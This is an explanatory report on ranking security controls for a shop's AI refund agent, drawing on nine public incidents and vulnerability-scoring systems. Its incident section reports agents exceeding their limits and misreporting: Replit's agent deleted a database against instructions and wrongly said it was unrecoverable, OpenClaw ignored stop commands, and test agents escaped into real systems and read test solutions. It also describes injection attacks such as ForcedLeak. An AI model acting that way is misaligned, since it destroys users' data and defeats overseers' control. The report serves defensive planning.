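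The category is broader than permissions, however. An agent with too much functionality may need fewer or narrower tools, and one with too much autonomy may need an approval step. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Wilson's remedies, which cover several of these problems: read-only tools, requests within the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson works for Exabeam, a security company.

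So the shop can't use the third-place ranking to choose between a narrower payment key and an approval step. It would need to know how many of the incidents came from excess permissions and how many from excess autonomy.

OWASP's round-up for the first quarter of 2026 is a little more specific. According to SC Media, it attributes many risks to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws rather than ordinary software bugs. But OWASP chooses which cases to include in these round-ups, and the one for the second quarter contains only six, too few to estimate how often any kind of incident happens.

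Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, agrees with containing damage in principle but worries that companies will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He argues that an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather companies detect failures quickly, find the cause and let the system adapt.

His objection is strongest against reviews that try to predict everything an agent might do. It's weaker against credential limits, because a key that can't send payouts prevents them even if nobody predicted why the agent might try. Quick detection also doesn't help much with a payment that can't be reversed.

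### Nine cases

Individual cases contain details that a category count leaves out. Of the nine well-known cases here, five happened in ordinary use, two were researchers' demonstrations, and two began in AI companies' own tests.

Two of the five incidents involved no attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Being able to restore the database greatly reduced the lasting loss, and that ability belongs to none of the three families of controls.

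The other case, listed in the AI Incident Database, is a report that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, while she was telling it to stop. Yue said she had asked it only to suggest what to delete.

The destructive prompt that a hacker slipped into Amazon Q's coding extension, also in July 2025, apparently caused no loss. The security company Koi, in an account that Digitpatrox reposted, says the tampered version was available for five days and that more than a million developers had the extension installed. Amazon says the extension wasn't functional during that time. The million figure is the number of people who might have been exposed, not a count of victims.

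Koi also discovered the malicious Postmark package, in September 2025. Early versions were harmless, but a later update copied emails to an outside address. From about 1,500 weekly downloads, Koi estimated that this affected about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Those figures are guesses, because they assume that a fifth of the downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

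The largest theft of the nine came through Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for websites. Google's threat intelligence team reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen the access tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. Over about ten days, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. One of them, Cloudflare, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data. The attackers used Drift's tokens directly, without going through the chat agent's model.

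In 2025, Noma Security demonstrated an attack called ForcedLeak, in which text in a web form for sales enquiries could make an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform send customer data to an outsider. Before Noma published the finding, Salesforce tightened its limits on the addresses that agents could contact.

The second demonstration, from 2026, concerns Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running agents. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed its own agent there and found that the account the platform assigned by default could read all the stored data in the customer's project. Google advised replacing the default account with one that has only the necessary permissions.

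The last two cases started as evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test of hacking ability left their intended environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the AI Incident Database, the models accessed test solutions before Hugging Face detected and contained them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

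Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package that one model published ran on 15 systems. The companies had given these agents hacking tasks, so the cases are a poor guide to how often a refund agent would breach a system.

### Which controls would have helped

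For fairness, this section grades each family on controls that a careful organisation might have had before the incident. Permissions means credentials limited to the task. Runtime controls means approval for irreversible actions, an isolated environment and an allowlist of outbound addresses. Vetting means known publishers, fixed versions and a review of each update. The grades are judgements and apply to the organisation that runs the agent.

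| Case | Kind | Permissions | Runtime controls | Connection vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent's error | Prevented | Prevented | No difference |
| OpenClaw | Agent's error | Prevented | Prevented | No difference |
| Amazon Q | Attack, no known loss | Limited | Limited | Prevented |
| Postmark package | Attack | No difference | No difference | Prevented |
| Drift tokens | Attack | Limited | No difference | No difference |
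| ForcedLeak | Demonstration | Limited | Prevented | No difference |
| Vertex AI | Demonstration | Prevented | Limited | Limited |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Evaluation failure | No difference | Prevented | No difference |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Evaluation failure | No difference | Prevented | No difference |
| **Total prevented** | | **3** | **5** | **2** |

Some grades are easy to defend, such as those for the Replit incident. Replit's agent couldn't have deleted Lemkin's production database if its login had lacked permission to change it. Checking the publisher of an MCP server wouldn't have helped, because the agent made the mistake by itself.

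Other cases are debatable. The Amazon Q extension came from a publisher that most companies trust, so a rule about known publishers would have let it through. A rule to wait a week before installing any update would have worked, since the tampered version was available for five days, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

In the Vertex AI case, an outbound allowlist might have stopped some data from leaving, and a code review might have caught a hostile agent before deployment. Neither would have fixed the account's excessive access. In the two evaluation failures, the agents went beyond the access the companies meant to give them, so narrower credentials would probably have changed little.

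Drift is the only case that offers a real comparison. The identity company Okta reported that attackers tried a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce account and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Other companies faced the same attackers with similar tokens and lost data. Okta's restriction counts as a permission under the switch-off test used earlier, since the token had no authority from any other address. If every careful organisation restricted tokens this way, the grade for permissions would change from "limited" to "prevented".

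Vetting made no difference in that row because a review would most likely have approved a well-known vendor. A company that had stopped using Drift but left it connected is an exception, because disconnecting it would have prevented the theft.

### How easily the totals change

Runtime controls come first in the table with five cases, but the lead depends on which cases are included and how they are graded. The next table changes one choice at a time:

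| Choice | Permissions | Runtime controls | Connection vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine cases, graded as above | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Leave out the two evaluation failures | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Count only the five cases from ordinary use | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Count each of Anthropic's three breaches separately | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Treat Okta's token restriction as normal practice | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Assume that people approve the deletions | 3 | 3 | 2 |
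| Give no credit for runtime controls that were there and failed | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The shop can reasonably leave out the evaluation failures because it doesn't ask its agent to hack anything. Permissions and runtime controls then tie. If the shop also leaves out the demonstrations, all three families tie. An AI company that runs hacking evaluations has good reason to keep the evaluation failures, and should rank isolation much higher.

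The assumption about approvals matters in the Replit and OpenClaw cases. Someone who has just told an agent to change nothing would probably refuse a request to delete the database. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If the person had approved the request without checking it, the approval step would have failed, but permissions would still have worked.

The more serious problem is that the first table counts incidents as preventable by runtime controls even when such controls failed. Both AI companies meant to contain their agents, and Agentforce already limited outbound addresses. Runtime controls would have prevented these incidents only without the faults that caused them, and it is easy to imagine a better control once the fault is known. A team buying a sandbox needs to know how often real sandboxes fail, including those set up by competent people.

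Hindsight also strengthens the argument for permissions in the Vertex AI case. After Unit 42's finding, it's obvious that the default account needed less access. Before the finding, a team would have had to notice the account, work out what it could reach and decide that the platform's own default was wrong.

To reduce hindsight bias, the engineer could first write down the shop's rules for keys, approvals and connections, then ask a colleague who knows the nine cases which cases the rules would have stopped. Having two colleagues grade the cases separately would also show how many of the answers are matters of opinion.

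Nothing similar can correct the bias in which cases get published. Koi, Noma and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and they look for the problems their products address. Journalists would rather report a deleted database than a hundred small mistakes. If the shop's agent pays forty undeserved refunds of $30 each, the shop loses $1,200 and no public incident database will record it. The records also leave out controls that work, because failed attacks are rarely written up. Okta's account is an exception, published only because the same attack succeeded elsewhere.

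### From cases to a yearly rate

An incident count has to be divided by the number of organisations exposed to give a rate. Koi estimated that the Postmark package affected 300 organisations. If 30,000 organisations were using MCP servers at the time, that is 1% of them, and if 300,000 were, it is 0.1%. Both totals are invented, but either percentage would be well below the rate the shop assumed in its loss formula, which was one hostile connection in ten years. The comparison also leaves out other malicious packages, some of which probably remain undiscovered.

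Costs are just as hard to find. OWASP's entry on the GPT-4.1 exploit lists financial losses as unreported. In the Drift incident, an affected company might have lost anything from a list of business contacts to a working password for another system. The shop could therefore use these cases to show how a loss might happen, but it would have to supply its own figures for frequency and cost.

The cases are more useful as exercises. The engineer could take the shop's refund agent through them in an afternoon:

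- Replit: could the agent delete the order database, and when did anyone last restore a backup?
- Drift: what could a thief do with the payment key from a computer outside the company?
- Postmark: which connections could change tonight without anyone at the shop noticing?
- ForcedLeak: if a ticket gave the agent instructions, where could it send a customer's details?

A bad answer to the second question points to the payment key, and a bad answer to the third points to vetting. The answers come from the shop's own systems, so this works even if the nine cases aren't typical. The shop could then keep a record of errors, blocked actions and near misses, with the amount at stake and the control that stopped each one. It would learn more about its refund agent from even a few months of these records than from another hundred public cases, because it would know how many tickets the agent had handled.

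## Keeping priorities stable as models, tools and attacks change

Even a ranking based on the shop's own records can go out of date within weeks, because a new model, an updated server or a new kind of attack can change one of the numbers used to make it. The engineer may never finish any of her three jobs if she reorders them after every change, but she may spend months on the wrong one if she never reorders them.

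### A new model with the same tools

Anthropic has an agent that helps its engineers respond to production failures. As Clinton describes it, the agent could read production logs, use Slack and draft a document for the review afterwards. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, the upgraded agent found the cause before any person had arrived. It then messaged another agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

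Anthropic had assessed the agent beforehand, and the worst outcome it could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. Anthropic missed the route through the second agent. That route presumably existed before the upgrade, since the first agent could already use Slack, but the older model hadn't used it.

Clinton considers the case a success because the human review worked, and he advises against basing limits on what today's model seems unable to do. This is one company's account of one agent, but the shop should still count whatever its refund agent could ask other agents or people to do, even if it has never asked.

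### Connections that change after someone approves them

OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read data today may gain a write action in an update. This risk is greatest for servers set to the latest version and lower for skills, which are mostly static files. Pinning a server to one version lets an organization choose when to review changes, but it delays security fixes. Pinning doesn't work for a server the vendor hosts, because the vendor decides what runs there.

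For a hosted server, the shop could save the server's list of tools and compare it with the current list whenever the agent starts. Any new or altered tool would stay blocked until its owner had reviewed it, which is close to what OpenAI recommends. This check would catch a new write action but not new code behind an unchanged description, so a server like Postmark's could start copying emails and still pass.

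Permissions can also drift. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, says that employees' access usually builds up gradually as they change roles. An agent's effective access, he says, can widen in the middle of a job, because the agent may work for several employees with different permissions or create another agent to do part of a task. If he is right, a yearly access review designed for staff will miss much of what agents do.

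### How far one published ranking moved

OWASP's lists of risks for language model applications show how much a respected ranking can change between editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025, so the two rankings are easy to compare. The 2026 positions here come from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

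| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Places moved | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| System prompt leakage (now hidden context exposure) | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
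| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| **Total** | | | **18** | **58** |

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. OWASP doesn't publish the figure, but it follows from the table:

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 58}{10 \times (10^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{348}{990} \approx 0.65$$

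That is moderate agreement, and two entries account for 41 of the 58. Some of the movement also came from changes OWASP made, including its first use of incident data. Help Net Security reports that output handling fell even though it now covers more kinds of problems.

The shop has less reason to react than you would expect from the 0.65. Injection and disclosure are still at the top, and supply chain, the entry most closely related to vetting, moved only one place. Excessive agency climbed, but the shop would have nothing to change if it had already put the payment key first because of what the key gives access to.

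### Starting from the facts that change slowly

The shop can keep its priorities stable by ranking its security jobs first by what the agent can reach, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how much the exposed money or data is worth. It can then use faster-changing facts, such as this month's attack technique, only to break ties.

The full-access payment key exposes the whole account, and the shop might never recover money paid out to a thief. Unreviewed connections expose customers' emails and records, which nobody can make private again once they leak. An approval step for large refunds protects a narrower set of payments. Restricting the key therefore comes first, reviewing the connections second and adding the approval step third. A new way to hide instructions in images wouldn't change this order, because a restricted key would still limit what a fooled agent could do.

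This method leaves out price and frequency, so it is a fallback for a team that can't fill in the loss table. It also depends on measuring reach properly, which even Anthropic failed to do at first.

Teams that patch software have a more developed version in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision-tree method that OWASP is adapting. As runZero's *Divining Risk* sets it out, an analyst answers a series of questions about a flaw:

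- Is anyone exploiting it, or has someone published a working exploit?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- How much control would a successful attack give?
- What would that do to the organisation's work and to people's safety?

The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from "track" (monitor it) to "act" (deal with it immediately). These decisions stay fairly stable because a small rise in the estimated chance of attack can change the decision only if it changes an answer.

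SSVC's drawback is that its ratings are coarse. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) applied SSVC to 659 flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and at least three quarters got the lowest rating. runZero, which sells software for finding a company's devices, adds that most teams don't know their own systems well enough to answer the last question. A team with one agent and twenty connections should know them well enough.

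A priority list based on daily exploitation forecasts can be steadier than one based on flaws' fixed properties. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compared CVSS, which scores severity from those properties, with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates every day how likely each flaw is to attract exploitation activity in the next 30 days. For flaws published between March and December 2025, the paper listed each system's top 5%, using scores from 7 days and then 30 days after publication. By the second date, 24.6% of the entries in the CVSS list had been replaced, compared with 13.5% for EPSS, even though individual flaws generally moved further in the full EPSS ranking.

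A flaw's severity score can change within weeks. One flaw had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside organisation a week after publication. By day 30, the US National Vulnerability Database had scored it 8.8, which took precedence under the researchers' rules, so the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. Less than eight weeks later, the US government confirmed that attackers were exploiting it.

If the shop scores its jobs, it should also write down how it breaks ties, because otherwise the order may change depending on who updates the spreadsheet. On the later CVSS list, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that all scored 9.8, so the choice among them came down to the earliest publication date.

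An organization should also stick with one scoring system. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems on 600 flaws, and according to Hellsten and colleagues, only five flaws made the top 100 in all four. Changing systems could therefore reorder a priority list more than a year of real events would.

### A separate reserve for emergencies

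Some events are too urgent to wait their turn in the set order of priorities. If a server the shop uses turns out to be stealing emails, the engineer has to deal with it that day. But if every alarm can interrupt her, she won't be following that order in practice.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has handled this since 2021 with a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. This short catalogue gained 122 entries in the six months to March 2026, about 20 a month, while more than 5,000 new vulnerabilities appeared each month in early 2026.

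In June, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer work on lower-risk ones. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, says the directive replaces a single deadline for all known exploited flaws with a graded scheme based on how exposed the system is, what evidence of exploitation exists and whether attackers can automate the attack. Permission to defer is as useful as the deadlines because it leaves time for planned work.

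CISA's catalogue covers flaws with CVE numbers, and a skill written to steal passwords usually won't have one, so the shop needs its own rule for emergencies. It could declare an emergency only when it uses the affected connection and someone is already exploiting that connection or could do irreversible harm before the next planned review.

If such an event takes four days to handle and happens every two months, it uses about 9% of the engineer's time. She could keep one day in ten free and spend it on the next planned job if no such event occurs.

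A rising risk score is a poor substitute for a confirmed event. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) examined 22 of the flaws added to the catalogue in those six months. The typical EPSS score moved 121 times as much after the listing as before it, and all 22 scores rose two days after the listing. The sample is small, and Netzer works for a company that sells an alternative to EPSS. The listing itself also causes part of the jump, since runZero names the catalogue as one of the inputs to EPSS. But a team that waits for the score to rise may be getting the same information two days after the catalogue published it.

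Better forecasts wouldn't remove the need for a reserve. In the study by Martinuz and Ceravolo, 40 of the 2025 flaws entered the catalogue in the 180 days after the 30-day scoring date. The EPSS list included 16 of them and the CVSS list 5, while 21, more than half, were on neither. For flaws from early 2026, the two lists included 3 and 4 out of 11, so each again missed more than half.

The first response to an emergency is usually to switch something off, and the shop can prepare for that with little effort. Clinton explains that in Anthropic's Claude Cowork an administrator can disable one connector's write operations, cut off one group of users, or turn off every connector at once. OpenAI notes that stopping an agent may leave a credential that still works, and that revoking the credential doesn't stop work already under way. The engineer should therefore practise both stopping agents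 and revoking their credentials.

### Deciding in advance when to look again

A reassessment trigger is a named change after which an organization must recheck its ranking of controls. OpenAI's checklist has four triggers: new tools, new data access, more autonomy and a new execution environment. The organization should add a new model to that list, because a model upgrade was the only change in Anthropic's case.

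| Trigger | Number in the loss formula that may move | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or a new action in an old one | Permitted | Can it write, send or delete? |
| New data source | Attempts, cost of one loss | Who can write to it, and what would a leak cost? |
| More autonomy | Not stopped | What can the agent finish before anyone else decides? |
| New model | Model goes along, agent's errors | Does it act differently on last month's tickets? |
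| New environment | Permitted, not stopped | Which credentials and addresses can it reach there? |

A trigger should lead to a short check of the number it affects, and only rarely to a new ranking. For a model upgrade, the engineer could add a few tickets with hidden instructions to last month's tickets, run them all through the new model with the payment service in test mode, and compare its tool calls with the old model's. That might take a day. If twenty unpinned servers each trigger a check whenever they change, she'll soon start ignoring the checks, which is another reason to pin versions and review updates in batches.

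The shop still needs fixed review dates, because some changes happen too gradually to trigger a review. Approvers pay less attention over time, the number of tickets rises, and a customer database grows from 5,000 people to 50,000. Clinton argues that a risk register reviewed every quarter goes out of date when systems change faster than that, and he wants to automate it. He is right about model and tool changes, but a quarterly review is frequent enough for gradual ones.

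### Rerunning the shop's figures

A break-even analysis asks how far one number has to move before the decision changes. In the invented example, a connection turns hostile 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Call that rate $r$. Since each compromise costs an average of $270,000 after the existing limits, the yearly savings are:

- vetting: $24,000 + $216,000 × $r$
- runtime controls: $75,000 + $135,000 × $r$
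- permissions: $100,000 + $180,000 × $r$

Vetting saves as much as runtime controls when $r$ is 51,000 ÷ 81,000, or about 0.63, and as much as permissions when $r$ is 76,000 ÷ 36,000, or about 2.1. With the other inputs fixed, compromises would have to become about six times as common before vetting saved more than runtime controls, and about 21 times as common before it saved more than permissions.

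The margins are much smaller once the shop subtracts each control's cost. They are smaller still if the Postmark case is typical and neither permissions nor runtime controls help against a hostile connection.

| What the shop compares | Vetting passes runtime controls at | Vetting passes permissions at |
|---|---|---|
| Loss removed | 0.63 a year | 2.1 a year |
| Loss removed minus cost | 0.20 | 0.86 |
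| Loss removed, if only vetting helps against hostile connections | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| The same, minus cost | 0.07 | 0.14 |

In the bottom row, vetting ranks above runtime controls at the original rate of 0.1, and it would rank above permissions at one compromise every seven years. The order looks very stable or very fragile depending on an assumption about how the controls work, and following the news won't show whether that assumption is right.

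The rate could also rise a lot. The share of skills that were malicious was perhaps 20 times as high on ClawHub during its worst campaign as in the large scans. If the shop's rate rose by the same factor, it would go from 0.1 to 2 a year. The shop could cause that rise by letting staff install skills from a different marketplace.

The forecast matters less for a shop that can afford both permissions and vetting. Under the example's original assumptions about how the controls work, buying both gives the largest net gain at any rate from just under 0.1 to about 3.2 compromises a year, so a better forecast within that range wouldn't change the purchase.

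If a more resistant model follows 1% of injections instead of 5%, the total yearly loss falls from $177,000 to $100,200. Permissions still save the most, $66,800, but they cost $60,000, for a net gain of $6,800. Vetting saves $26,400 and costs $15,000, for a larger net gain of $11,400. Runtime controls roughly break even, and permissions and vetting together net just $600.

Those figures cover one year of savings. If the narrower key needs no further spending and vetting doesn't need repeating, permissions overtake vetting after about 13 months, even at 1%. Vetting will probably need repeating before then, since connections keep changing.

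The gain in resistance may not last either. Current models differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions, so if the shop moved to a cheaper one next spring, it could lose that gain immediately. It would want the narrower key in place before switching.

### How big a change should change the order

In the shop's original figures, permissions plus vetting beat permissions alone by only $200. Lowering the compromise rate from 0.10 to 0.09 would make permissions alone the better plan by about $500. Nobody can estimate the rate that precisely, so the shop would be switching plans in response to estimation error.

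The shop can prevent this by requiring a minimum improvement before it changes plans. With a $5,000 minimum, a shop starting from permissions alone wouldn't add vetting until the estimated rate reached about 0.17 compromises a year, or one every six years. The minimum should at least cover the cost of switching, including abandoned work, the time to set up the new job and any period with less protection.

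Work in progress raises that cost quickly. Suppose the shop has spent $20,000 of the $60,000 for permissions when the more resistant model arrives, and a half-finished project saves nothing. Finishing would cost another $40,000 and save $66,800, a gain of $26,800. Dropping it for vetting would gain $11,400. With nothing yet spent, vetting would be ahead by $4,600, so the engineer should finish the permissions project once she has spent more than $4,600 on work she can't reuse.

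EPSS has no such margin, and although few of its scores move much, some change sharply. Hellsten and colleagues cite an analysis in which an average of 677 out of roughly 270,000 flaws changed score each day. In a month of data from spring 2025, runZero found 73 one-day jumps of 50 percentage points or more, and over 300 sharp drops.

A flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, had the biggest jump. Its score was 12.5%, rose to between 27% and 32% on four separate days, and fell back each time before jumping to 93.6% on the last day. A team with a threshold of 20% would have added the flaw to its list and removed it four times before that last day, while a team with a threshold of 50% would have acted only once.

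runZero interprets jumps like that last one as signs of new exploitation activity, but even that one may not have been. Of the 20 largest jumps, 12 happened on the same day, which a change in the model's input data would explain better than a dozen unrelated attacks.

Scores can also change because the formula has improved. A new version of EPSS took over on 15 June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it ranks exploited flaws 23% better than the old one. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, which tracks one flaw, records an 18-fold rise in its score that day, from 0.04% to 0.71%. Trend Micro warned its customers of a similar effect the same month, when it changed how it calculates risk scores.

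When a scoring method changes, an organization should first rescore its old facts with the new method. Any difference from the old scores comes from the method, and only later changes in the scores reflect new information about the risk.

### When a stable order is wrong

All these methods make a ranking harder to change, even when it is a bad one. The better evidence that this is a problem with CVSS is that its 2025 list included only 5 of the 40 flaws that were later exploited. runZero accuses CVSS of an "illusion of stability" because its scores cluster around the same values over both 76 days and five years. That is weaker evidence, because scores with a steady distribution can still differ in useful ways, as people's heights do.

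A year in which no connection turns hostile is weak evidence that the shop's engineer has estimated the rate correctly. If connections turn hostile 0.1 times a year, the chance of a year without one is 90%. At 0.63 times a year, where vetting starts to save more than runtime controls, the chance is still 53%.

The shop can learn more from a bad year. At the assumed rate, the chance of one hostile connection in a year is about 10%, so a single one could be bad luck. The chance of two is about 0.5%, so if the shop sees two, it should assume its estimate was wrong and redo the ranking.

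The company can get earlier warnings by counting events that happen more often than losses. Counting connections that changed without a review would help show whether vetting deserves a higher place. Counting calls that the payment service refused for lack of authority would show what the narrower key is stopping. Staff may notice trouble first. Scott says Immuta's employees are often the first to see an agent behaving badly. Staff need an easy way to report such behavior, and someone has to read the reports.

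Each ranking should come with the figures that would change it. Under the original assumptions, the shop could write: "Permissions before vetting, unless the model follows fewer than 1.6% of injections or more than 0.86 connections a year turn hostile." Anyone who later sees a test result or a new incident can check it against this rule without knowing how the engineer calculated the thresholds.

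Once a year, the engineer could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the current order to rank the jobs from scratch. Some of their disagreement will be noise. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professionals who use CVSS, in which the same person scored the same flaw differently at different times. They should therefore compare the facts behind their rankings and ignore small gaps in the scores. If the colleague has found an agent, a credential or a connection that the engineer didn't know about, the old order was wrong, even if it had seemed stable.
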